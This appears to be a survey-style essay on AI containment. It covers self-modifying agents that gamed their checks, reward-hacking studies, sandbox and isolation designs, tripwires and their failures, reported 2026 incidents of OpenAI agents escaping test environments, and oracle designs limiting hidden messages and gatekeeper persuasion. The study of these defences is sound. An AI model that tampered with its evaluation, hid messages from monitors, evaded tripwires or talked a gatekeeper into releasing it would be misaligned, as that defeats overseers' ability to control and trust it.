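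*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports similar behaviour that nobody had intended. The system wrote and ran its own machine learning experiments, with minimal sandboxing. When experiments ran over the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This broke a rule but was not an escape, because the system sent nothing out. In another run, the system's code kept relaunching the system until somebody stopped it by hand. Runaway programs are a common programming mistake, so the relaunching is not clear evidence of a drive to make copies.

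Developers have since built agents meant to rewrite themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several, including one that changes its own tools while working on a task. The best known is probably the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It started with a single coding agent. In each round, the program picks an agent from its archive, has it change its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. New agents join the archive if they still run and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on one benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another.

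The agents could change only the code around the language model, not the model itself or the process that chose which agents to develop. They ran in sandboxes with time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But they found one clear case of gaming in a separate run of 150 rounds. They had asked the system to stop the model from pretending to use tools that it had not used, and they scored each agent on three tasks, with a maximum score of 2. One agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored 2 without solving it, by removing the records that the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that agents gamed the check more often when the code was visible.

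This agent used permitted self-modification to tamper with its reward. It did not change the scoring program, but part of the evidence the program used was in the agent's own code. Developers of a system that can edit itself therefore have to ask which parts of the system the scoring depends on.

A later audit suggests that such changes may be common in self-improving agents. For *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had a language model examine the published records of five systems, round by round. It looked for improper changes to the harness, the code that surrounds a model and manages its tools, memory and testing. Four of the systems improve agents by rewriting this code. The fifth, a research system called ScientistOne, edits its workspace but does not evolve its own harness.

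| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Average findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some changes from the first ten rounds were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. Every later version of a self-modifying agent may therefore inherit an improper change to its code, whereas cheating on a single task ends with that task.

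False alarms could account for a fair part of the higher percentages. The real records have no verified labels, so Wang and colleagues measured the auditor's accuracy on changes they had planted. It found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted harmless edits. That 6.3% applies to each edit, and a round can contain many. If a round had ten harmless edits, each with a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag about 48% of clean rounds. The true figure is probably lower, because the planted harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering and most ordinary edits do not.

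"Tampering" is also a broad term in this audit. It covers a result credited to the wrong version of an agent or a missing item in a required set, regardless of intent. Almost half of the findings for AFlow concerned the attribution of sources, while 59% of those for HyperAgents were in the code that evaluates the agents, which is much closer to reward tampering. An agent can corrupt its own records without malicious intent, so the audit is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' report that they saw nothing malicious.

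Self-modification does not always make gaming worse. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system called AIDE² rewrite a research agent's code. Over eight days, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. They then tested the agents on speeding up small programs for graphics processors, a type of task that had played no part in the selection. They counted a speed-up as reward hacking when it appeared in the isolated test but did not carry over to real use. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for an agent that people had engineered. The fall amounts to only about nine of the 38 test cases, and Srikanth and colleagues could not say which rewrites caused it.

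The design of AIDE² may have helped, because it accepted a rewrite only if the rewritten agent did better on data it had never seen. An agent therefore could not succeed just by exploiting the score it was shown. The final agent also repaired a faulty scoring program that had been failing every test case whenever one crashed. Srikanth and colleagues present this as the opposite of exploiting the fault, which seems fair. But the agent had changed how its own work was scored, and the repair would probably have raised its score. A container that forbids any change to the scoring would have to treat this repair as a violation. A container that allows helpful changes would need somebody to judge which changes are helpful.

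In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested the simpler policy of locking the scorer. They told two small open models to improve a score on three machine learning tasks, without mentioning tampering. They ran 240 trials with each model under each set of access rules. The agents tried to change the scoring code in half the trials. When the score came from a protected copy outside the workspace, none of these attempts succeeded, though the typical run took 25% to 31% longer.

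The figure of one half may overstate the models' tendency to cheat, because Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the main scoring file as an attempt, whatever its purpose. They also used two agent set-ups, and a rate of exactly one half for both models could mean that one set-up edited the file every time and the other never did. The result for the locked scorer is more reliable, but it holds only while the agent cannot write outside its workspace. Atinafu and Cohen did not test attacks on the operating system and do not claim to have built a complete sandbox. An agent that gained new powers through a flaw in its own software might also reach the protected copy, unless something outside the agent's process stopped it.

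## Isolation by hardware and software

The container is responsible for stopping an agent from outside the agent's own process. *The AGI Containment Problem* sets out six requirements for a container, starting from an ideal in which an AI system behaves like a mathematical function. The system takes a known set of inputs, returns a known set of outputs and changes nothing else, and the same inputs always give the same outputs. Each requirement rules out a way a real program could depart from that ideal.

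| Requirement | What it rules out | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Internet access, radio signals, reading deleted files left on a disk | People and computers outside |
| Trustworthy logs | A system altering the records of its own run | The developers' knowledge of what happened |
| Reliable checks | A system removing its tripwires or studying them in detail | The developers' chance to stop a run in time |
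| Reproducible runs | Randomness from any source except a recorded starting number | The ability to repeat odd behaviour and study it |
| Secure reset | Changes to the hardware that outlast a test | Later tests on the same machine |
| Separation between tests | Messages between experiments that share hardware | The independence of each result |

Only the ban on unintended channels closely matches confinement as Yampolskiy defines it. Most of the other requirements concern whether people can trust the results they get. For example, a programmer who pauses a system and inspects it should see the computation it performed, not a display the system controls.

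Reproducibility is also a check on isolation. If two runs with the same inputs and random seed differ, the software may be handling randomness carelessly, or the system may have received an input that nobody listed. Exact repetition is difficult with large models because many processors add numbers at once, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6.

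Secure reset brings back Lampson's memoryless condition. It requires more than erasing a disk, because disks, network cards and other components contain firmware, low-level software that survives a reinstall of the operating system. The paper therefore says that a contained system should never have access that would let it rewrite firmware. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, but according to the paper, developers could build a container that did from existing tools and a few new parts.

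### Six ways to isolate a program

The simplest measure is an air gap, which means the machine has no cable or radio link to any outside network. This blocks ordinary internet access even if the system finds a flaw in every piece of software on the machine. But people can undermine it by plugging in a cable to get around a technical problem. Computers also give off faint radio signals that vary with their work, and a system could in principle use these to communicate with someone nearby. Shielding against this exists, but mainly the military uses it.

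Even a perfect air gap protects only the systems outside it. Babcock and colleagues stress that it does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. Suppose that a model on a disconnected server alters its own log and leaves some code in a disk's firmware. The developers read a clean log, approve the model for release and later move the disk to a machine with an internet connection. They have then carried a false result and a tampered disk across the air gap, although nothing crossed it electronically.

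Safe programming languages work at the level of the AI program itself. In a memory-safe language, automatic checks keep the program from reading or writing memory it should not touch, so a stray value cannot overwrite its instructions. This is the most direct protection against self-exploitation. But it does not cover the unprotected libraries that such programs usually call, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly. Researchers have corrupted memory from within a memory-safe language by causing a hardware fault.

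An operating-system sandbox limits a program to a list of files and functions that it will need. The operating system receives the list before any risky code runs and blocks everything else. Someone testing a game-playing agent might let it read the game and write a single results file. The sandbox then protects the other files and the network, with little loss of speed. The weakness is that the program must still make some permitted requests, and the operating system that handles them is large and complicated, a difficulty that Lampson's supervisor also posed.

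A virtual machine gives the program its own operating system, which runs inside the real one, and processor features help keep the two apart. An AI system that took over the inner operating system would still be inside the virtual machine, whose software controls its network access and keeps it away from the firmware. This isolates the program considerably better than a sandbox alone, but people have found flaws in virtual machines that let a program inside affect the computer outside.

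In 2016, sandboxing tools were particularly weak at isolating graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. These chips had very complex firmware and shared memory with the host computer, but lacked the protections of ordinary processors. The hardware that AI developers most needed was therefore among the hardest to isolate. The tools were also not designed for large AI systems, which run on many connected machines. Babcock and colleagues expected containers to need a trusted enforcement program next to the untrusted AI process on every machine, with the machines connected to one another but not to the internet.

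In instruction-level emulation, an emulator reads each of the AI program's instructions, works out what it would do and updates a simulated processor and memory, so the instructions never run directly on the real processor. Analysts of malicious software often use this technique because they can record every step and stop at any point. It can therefore help with logs, checks and reproducibility, which an air gap does not help with. The main objection is that emulation takes much more computation, since the emulator may need many instructions to imitate one. A tenfold slowdown would turn a one-month training run into a ten-month one. The emulator can also have flaws, as in the Mario thought experiment.

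The most unusual measure is to run the AI system on encrypted data, using homomorphic encryption. In a toy version, the owner of two numbers, 3 and 5, hides them by adding the secret numbers 40 and 17. A machine without access to the secrets receives 43 and 22, adds them and returns 65. The owner subtracts 57, the sum of the secrets, and gets the right answer, 8. Real schemes use much stronger encryption and also allow multiplication. Addition and multiplication together are enough to build any computation of a fixed length.

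Babcock and colleagues include this among their strongest measures and cite a 2010 post by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The machine would perform the same operations whatever the system was computing, and its memory would contain only scrambled numbers. The system would therefore find it very hard to produce a particular value that triggered a flaw in the machine, and it could not signal through the machine's timing.

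Encryption adds so much overhead that Babcock and colleagues do not expect developers in a competitive field to accept it. Somebody still has to decrypt the system's answer, which can mislead that person as easily as an answer from any other container. Encryption also hinders oversight, because a monitoring program without the key cannot read the system's reasoning.

### Systems that find unknown flaws

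How well software contains an AI depends on how hard the software's undiscovered flaws are to find. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that were easy enough for a human to find, but they saw no reason to think any existing product could withstand an intelligence greater than ours. They were making a forecast about future systems. In 2026, current models, with people's help and encouragement, found important flaws that experts had missed or underestimated.

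Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one such result. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would remain secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in the field, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

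The same model also made the best attack of its kind on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, and the attack is still impractical against it. Neither result endangers any system in use.

The main homomorphic encryption schemes, which an encrypted container would depend on, rely like HAWK on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic states that the attack is specific to HAWK and does not affect lattice-based cryptography in general, so it gives no reason to think that an encrypted container would fail. But it does make a few years of expert review less reassuring.

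Two details of the AES work also matter for anyone building a container. At first the model would not work on the problem because it considered progress impossible, and it began only after some encouragement from a researcher. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have badly underestimated what the model could do. The model found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If checking takes that much longer than discovery, the people responsible for a container may fall behind in repairing it.

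Evidence from ordinary software is more relevant to the container's own problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the makers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in October 2026. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the two flaws had already come up in a security audit in 2024. PHP's security team had struggled to agree on a fix, partly because every option had drawbacks and partly because nobody knew how an attacker could use the flaw to run code on other people's machines. Both flaws drew serious attention only after AI companies reviewed the software in August 2026.

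People who maintain large programs often postpone repairs to flaws that seem hard to exploit, which is reasonable when they have many other things to do. But that judgement depends on how skilled they expect an attacker to be. A more capable AI system could make a known flaw dangerous without anyone changing the program, which may be as worrying for containment as the discovery of a new flaw.

In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI put its model Astra in the highest category of its cybersecurity scale. The company believed that Astra, with "the right tools and access", could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The people who build a container can withhold some of these tools and access, for example by keeping the container's source code and manuals away from the model.

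Defenders can use the same abilities to inspect a container before they put anything dangerous in it. They have the source code, can take their time and can repair what they find. But they need to find every serious flaw, because a system trying to escape needs only one usable route.

### Several barriers and one opponent

Defence in depth means using several different barriers, so that the failure of one does not defeat the whole. *The AGI Containment Problem* outlines a layered design in which a system has to break an inner layer before it can probe the next. For instance, it might have to overcome a safe language, then a sandbox, then a virtual machine. Babcock and colleagues advise combining different types of measures, because two products of the same type tend to have similar weaknesses.

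The appeal of this is easy to see in numbers. Suppose that a container has three barriers and that each fails in one test out of ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same test is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Independence here means that the failure of one barrier tells us nothing about whether the others will fail. This is plausible for some accidents, such as unrelated hardware faults in three separate devices.

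Independence is much less plausible when one system is trying to get past all three barriers. The chance that all three fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, times the chance that the third fails given that both the others have. A system that has already broken a well-made sandbox is probably good at finding flaws, so the chance that it can also break the virtual machine is higher than one in ten.

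To see how much this can matter, suppose that one tested system in ten is highly skilled and gets past any given barrier 90% of the time. The other nine get past a given barrier only about 1.1% of the time. Each barrier still fails in one test out of ten overall:

(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.011) ≈ 0.1.

But the chance that all three fail is now about

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.073,

because the less skilled systems add almost nothing. That is about one test in 14, or 73 times the figure for independent failures, although nobody has made any individual barrier worse. If the barriers failed only against highly skilled systems, and always failed together, the combined rate would be one in ten, and the second and third barriers would add no protection at all.

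Factors besides the system's skill can also link the barriers' failures. The system may learn something from breaking one barrier that helps it break the next. The barriers may share a component, or the same engineer may have made the same mistake in setting up each one. Using dissimilar barriers reduces these shared weaknesses, but the failures remain linked because every barrier faces the same system.

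A system may also be able to bypass several layers at once. *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that a system could gain control at a higher level through its outputs, without first breaking out of the virtual machine. An image it produces might contain a hidden message for the person looking at it, or exploit a fault in the software that displays it. A container with five layers might then have only one or two along that route.

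Layers are still worth having, because attacking several barriers takes longer than attacking one and gives the system more chances to make a detectable mistake. That benefit depends on a person or an automated monitor watching for those mistakes.

### Checks on plans and checks on execution

A tripwire can halt a system after its first failed attempt to break a barrier. Without one, the system can try again, perhaps thousands of times. If the developers reset the machine after the halt, the system also loses any progress it had made.

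Babcock and colleagues distinguish semantic tripwires, which check the content of a system's thoughts or plans, from technical tripwires, which check how the program executes. A semantic tripwire might halt a system that is planning to deceive its developers, while a technical one might halt a system because its code has changed or because code is running where none should be.

Checks on plans and checks on execution can each miss what the other would catch. A system can plan to give its testers a misleading answer without changing any code or opening a forbidden file, so a check on execution may have nothing to detect. A check on plans could catch this, but only if the developers know how to recognise such a plan in the system's internal workings. A check on execution does not require that knowledge, but it usually cannot respond until the system has acted.

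In 2017 Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design the contents of semantic tripwires, since nobody knew what algorithms advanced systems would use. Developers have since begun to use checks of this kind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that examine a model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of one) it produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's available reasoning and tool use. The system therefore checks both plans and execution. OpenAI estimated that the system added about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

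Such checks work only if the model's internal activity and written reasoning reveal what it intends. They may not, especially if the model has learned what its overseers look for. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted to keep the details of tripwires out of any memory the system could read. They also suggested placing tripwires on false escape routes to detect a system looking for a way out.

False alarms are a more mundane problem. If a check wrongly flags one run in a thousand and a laboratory does 50,000 runs a day, its staff will face 50 false alarms daily. They may start to ignore the alarms or switch the check off, which Babcock and colleagues warned could be disastrous. OpenAI's rules of August 2026 deal with this by making a pause the default response to the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is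 false.

Babcock and colleagues suggest that a tripwire might need to withhold some details of what happened from the people who investigate the alarm. Otherwise, a system could deliberately set off the alarm to get a message to someone who would not normally read its output.

### OpenAI's isolation practice in 2026

OpenAI tightened its isolation measures after its models left a test environment in July 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents got out and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and announced new measures on 18 August.

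OpenAI's measures follow the reasoning behind defence in depth fairly closely. OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for programs that run model-written code and for other software that a model's output might compromise. It also designed its network controls so that one compromised program or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. This is a more modest aim than stopping a system that can compromise several programs or services in succession.

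On 20 September, a research model nonetheless gained limited internet access during a test. Kahn concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. That is a fair judgement of OpenAI's protection at the time, but the incident is weaker evidence against the design, because the company had only started to introduce the new requirements in August.

The incident also showed that a tripwire can detect a breach without halting the system. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* also reports that the shutdown failed.

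OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Later that month, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline environment for training and evaluation, with several layers of isolation. The company had used its strongest models to test the boundaries.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats sandboxing as one layer of defence in depth. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, models in the research stage now train without live internet access, and monitors track everything the most capable ones do. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. OpenAI also regularly has teams of models try to escape or get online, so that it can find weaknesses first.

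Training without live internet access is not necessarily training behind an air gap. EconoTimes describes isolated computing environments and network barriers, which can have faults that physical disconnection avoids. Training offline may also make runs easier to reproduce, because a fixed environment can give a model the same material each time, while the live web changes constantly.

OpenAI stops runs with a central system, described in *Control Room*, that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed to halt output if it goes down itself. Without this safeguard, a failure of the shutdown mechanism would leave the model running, as happened in September.

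The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the model, not from its first forbidden action. If monitoring again took 15 minutes to raise the alarm and the decision followed at once, the model would have about 15 and a half minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. Nearly all of that time would pass before the alarm, so faster detection would now help much more than a faster shutdown. Fifteen minutes may also be enough for a fast system to send data out or start a copy of itself elsewhere, and stopping the original would not undo either.

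OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach, and EconoTimes reports that the July incident showed isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. The strictest isolation applies only during the research stage. Before employees use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. If the model passes the safety review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. Protection then depends much more on monitoring and the model's own behaviour.

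## Yampolskiy's proposal: limiting what the system can say

Even a flawless container has to let answers out, and the people who read them may act on them. In his 2012 article, Yampolskiy proposes restricting the conversation to make this route safer. Babcock and colleagues list three main parts of the proposal: a protocol that guards against hidden messages, a ranking of communication levels by how much information the two sides share, and the idea of safe questions. They say that with such limits "even a superintelligent AI could not trick an operator into doing something dangerous". Yampolskiy is one of Babcock's co-authors, but in his own article he claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm, and the details fit that claim better.

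### The levels and the messages they let through

According to a later summary that Yampolskiy co-wrote, the levels run from unrestricted communication down to none. At the top level, the system can discuss anything with anyone, so the container adds little protection. The bottom level is Chalmers's world that nobody observes. Yampolskiy recommends a level in between, at which people ask only safe questions.

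*The AGI Containment Problem* bases the choice of policy on the developers' estimate of the system's intelligence. Past some level of intelligence, they should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system, and past a higher one they should handle even its log files and performance figures with great care. Much of the evidence for the estimate will come from the system itself, and if it hides some of its ability, the developers will choose a policy that is too permissive. Starting with the strictest policy and relaxing it gradually is safer, though, as in Chalmers's plan, the system's good behaviour may be a pretence.

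Developers can also restrict the form of the answers. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012), a companion to the article, describes question-answering systems ranging from one that can answer any question to one that can reply only "yes", "no" or "unknown" on a single subject.

A narrow format also helps against steganography, the hiding of a message inside something that looks innocent. A system could hide a message in the many small details of a picture or a page of prose that a reader would not notice, but a one-word answer has no spare detail to use. Babcock and colleagues suggest adding noise to remove such messages, controlling how people view the output, and keeping the system from reaching untrained staff, who may not realise that a message on a screen could be meant for them. Noise works better on pictures than on prose, because a slightly altered picture looks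 the same but a randomly altered sentence may mean something else.

One of Yampolskiy's precautions, also relevant to self-exploitation, is to obscure the system's source code and hardware configuration and to supply important modules only in homomorphically encrypted form. The system could then compute with those modules but not analyse them.

### How much ten answers can carry

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, the amount of information needed to choose between two possibilities. A session of ten such answers has 1,024 possible patterns, so it carries at most 10 bits, too few for an argument or a set of instructions. A thousand sessions could carry up to 10,000 bits, enough for about 1,250 characters of ordinary computer text, or roughly 200 words, the length of a short letter.

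Small changes to the format can change these figures a lot. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a short companion to a longer paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests three answers: "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer carries up to about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3), and ten answers can form 59,049 patterns. A probability given to three digits, such as 0.731, can take about a thousand values, so one such answer can carry nearly as much information as ten yes/no answers, although the paper points out that people would need fewer follow-up questions.

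All of these figures are upper limits on the information the answers can carry. To send a hidden message, the system has to give some answers it would not otherwise have given, and people who can check those answers may catch it. It also needs a receiver who will piece the message together. If the system controls how long it takes to reply, the delays can carry additional information, which the figures don't count, so the container should release every answer after the same interval.

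To spread a message over many sessions, a system also needs some way to keep track of what it has already sent. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, examines a design by the philosopher Toby Ord that removes the system's memory by resetting it after every answer and allows it to answer only yes/no questions. This is close to Lampson's memoryless program. The design makes a long message harder to send, but perhaps not impossible, because identical copies of a system may reason alike without remembering one another.

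Limiting output also doesn't limit how long the system can think about each answer. Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who imagined a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly. Vinge expected that over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to bring freedom. At that ratio, a system that can send only ten bits has almost two years to choose them for every minute of the operator's time.

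### When one bit is too many

Even a system that can send only one bit, the strictest limit short of silence, can cause harm. If engineers ask whether a bridge design is safe and the system wrongly answers "yes", they may build a bridge that collapses.

A limit on bits, like Lampson's cap on leakage, does not limit the harm a message can do. It helps against long arguments and detailed instructions, which need many bits, but does almost nothing to protect against a false answer to an important question.

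Safe questions are meant to fill this gap. Yampolskiy defines them as questions that a person could answer without a superintelligence's help. In his example, a researcher has two possible cures for cancer and asks which to pursue first. Yampolskiy argues that the system's advice saves time but does not really change the outcome, because the researcher could in principle have found the better treatment alone.

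The example works well if a trial will expose a bad answer. Suppose that only one of the two cures works and that each trial takes three years. A researcher who chose by tossing a coin would need either three or six years, or four and a half on average. Honest advice reduces this to three years, while a lie increases it to six, a year and a half longer than the average with no system at all. Patients may die in that time, but the researcher will eventually find the working cure, and people can estimate the possible loss before they ask.

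Yampolskiy's argument is weaker when a bad option can pass the check. For example, both cures might work in trials, but one might cause serious illness twenty years later. A researcher choosing alone would have an even chance of avoiding the harmful cure, whereas a hostile system could ensure that it was chosen. Over ten such choices, the researcher would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of hitting any particular combination by luck, while a system that supplied all ten answers could select that combination every time. The researcher could have reached the same result unaided, but the system would have made an unlikely result certain. The check therefore has to cover every property that people care about, including those they did not ask about.

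People also have to check the answer. If checking takes as long as answering the question themselves, they gain little, and if they skip it, calling the question safe doesn't protect them. The best questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. Factoring 8,633 by hand takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone given the factor 89 can divide and get 97. A strict reading of Yampolskiy's definition would rule out the same question about a number too large for anyone to factor, even though people could still verify the answer by multiplying. It would probably be better to require only that people can check the answer and do so before acting on it.

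This conflicts with the limit on bits, because an answer that people can check often has to include its evidence. Asked whether 8,633 is prime, a system can reply "no" in one bit, but then the questioner must either trust it or redo the work. Adding the factor 89 takes another seven bits and lets the questioner check the answer with one division. For a bridge or a mathematical proof, the evidence could fill many pages, and a long text gives a system room to persuade or to hide a message. People can reduce this risk by having a simple program check the evidence and show them only whether it passed, but that works only where such a program exists. Babcock and colleagues list how much information people can exchange with a system at maximum security as a problem for further research.

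Allowing only safe questions also rules out some of those people would most want a superintelligence to answer, the ones no human expert could. The remaining questions may still be valuable, since much of research is choosing which of several promising ideas to test. But people would have to check the results at human speed. If a team needed a month to check each answer, as with Claude Mythos Preview's attack on the weakened cipher, it could safely use about twelve answers a year.

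### Oracles with extra precautions

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an oracle AI as a system that has no physical means of acting and communicates with people only through text. The paper argues that a safe oracle should be much easier to build than a safe system that acts freely. Groups with opposed politics or religions would each want a free system to promote their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

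The paper supports this by appealing to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of something. A full description of any group's values would be very long, while "stay in the box and answer accurately" seems short. The comparison is suggestive, but it probably understates how complex the oracle's instructions need to be, because an accurate answer can still mislead by what it leaves out, and deciding which omissions matter requires some knowledge of what people value. The paper does not take the argument too literally, and it also concedes that an oracle's owners could use it selfishly or destructively.

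The paper then adds further precautions, and it is candid about what most of them can do.

| Precaution | Intended effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only three possible answers | Slows down attempts at social engineering | The answers can still steer people |
| Reset after each run | Prevents some long-term plans | Other kinds of plan remain possible |
| Virtual machines inside one another | Adds false levels of reality around the system | Mainly suits technical systems given technical questions |
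| Restricted input | Keeps the system ignorant | Any question may reveal a great deal |
| Tempting forbidden resources | Exposes a system that breaks its rules | Nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap |
| Random checks on answers | Estimates how trustworthy the system is | People must be able to solve the questions themselves |
| Several different oracles | Makes it hard to agree on a lie | The oracles must not communicate |

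Yampolskiy appears much less hopeful than Chalmers about restricting what the system learns. A superintelligence could infer more from a question than the people who wrote it, and they would have no way of knowing how much they had revealed.

Random checks suit safe questions, because both require questions that people could answer given enough time. The paper proposes testing about a thousand answers thoroughly. People should choose these answers at random after the system has replied, since it might behave differently on a question it expected them to check. If all thousand answers were correct, people could be 95% confident that the system's error rate was below about 0.3%.

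A random check would be reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but a system that lies strategically needs to succeed only once. If it gave 100,000 answers and lied in one of them, a random check of a thousand would have a 1% chance of finding the lie. The paper claims that such a check gives a good estimate of trustworthiness "no matter how many questions we asked", which is true for the average answer but not for the single most important one, which people should check regardless.

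Comparing several oracles has a different weakness, because it relies on there being so many possible lies that two oracles are unlikely to choose the same one. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two dishonest oracles will agree on it without any contact. If the oracles had to choose one of a thousand materials, two that each picked a wrong one at random would agree only once in 999 cases. A format narrow enough to prevent persuasion therefore makes this check much weaker, and developers who combine the two may get less protection than they expect.

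The paper concedes that several risks remain even with good precautions. Besides persuading its guards, an oracle could provide useful technology with a harmful feature that nobody detects. It could also become so important to the economy or society that people would not dare to turn it off. Asking only safe questions would not prevent this dependence, which can grow even if every answer is correct.

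The authors expected the largest gains to come from the system's motivation. They thought people probably already knew how to restrict a system physically, and that checks on its behaviour were too uncertain to rely on. Their view of physical restriction looks optimistic after the OpenAI incidents of 2026, though they had mostly simple barriers in mind, such as concrete walls, and those incidents involved software. If developers could give an oracle reliably good motives, they would need the other precautions much less.

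Armstrong and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Security Solutions for Intelligent and Complex Systems*, later combined the work on oracles with the confinement protocol. They ask whether any strategy reduces the risk enough to make it permissible to build a system in confinement that would be impermissible to build unconfined. This is a more demanding test than whether confinement helps, because a precaution might halve the danger and still leave it too high to justify running the system.

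### The gatekeeper

All of these designs leave a person in control of whether the system gets out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, reported role-plays meant to test whether a system could persuade such a person to release it. He played a confined AI, and another person played the gatekeeper, who could give it full access to the outside world. They communicated only by text. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gatekeepers would receive $10 if they kept the AI confined. Three of the five let it out. *The AGI Containment Problem* reports that other people have since replicated the result.

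Yampolskiy objects in his article that Yudkowsky's experiments were "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". But in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* he writes that Yudkowsky had "demonstrated" that human-level intelligence is enough to escape, and that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to discredit the idea of an AI box. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "demonstrated" means only that such an escape happened.

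Many people are confident that they would never open the exit, yet some gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's role-plays did. A single genuine case is enough to refute the claim that nobody could be persuaded, even though Yudkowsky set out to find one. But the conversations remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would have worked outside a game.

The role-plays are very weak evidence of how often persuasion would succeed. Three releases out of five would be statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample. They were instead volunteers, who may differ from the people a laboratory would choose and train. The replications add less evidence than they seem to, because a surprising success is more likely to attract attention than an uneventful failure. A useful estimate would require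 many gatekeepers, rules fixed in advance and a full count of the attempts.

A real gatekeeper would have more reason to refuse than one in the game, who loses only $10 by giving in, because a release might endanger everyone. A real laboratory could also require several people to agree. But a real system might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, and it could keep trying. If each shift carried a 1% chance that the gatekeeper would give in, and the shifts were independent, the chance of at least one release over a hundred shifts would be about 63%.

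Yudkowsky could write whatever he liked in the role-plays, but Yampolskiy recommends restricting the conversation, and a system limited to ten yes/no answers could not make an argument. The role-plays therefore support Yampolskiy's advice against open conversation more than they count against his protocol. They don't show how a gatekeeper would respond to years of useful one-word answers. Yampolskiy also warns that information can harm the person who receives it and that a guard's mental state could be a target, which is another reason to keep the answers short.

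### Approving the answers in advance

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) starts by assuming that the box is perfect and the system can affect the world only through its answers. It then proposes two designs. The first, a counterfactual oracle, is certain to shut down before anyone reads its answers, so it has no motive to manipulate its readers.

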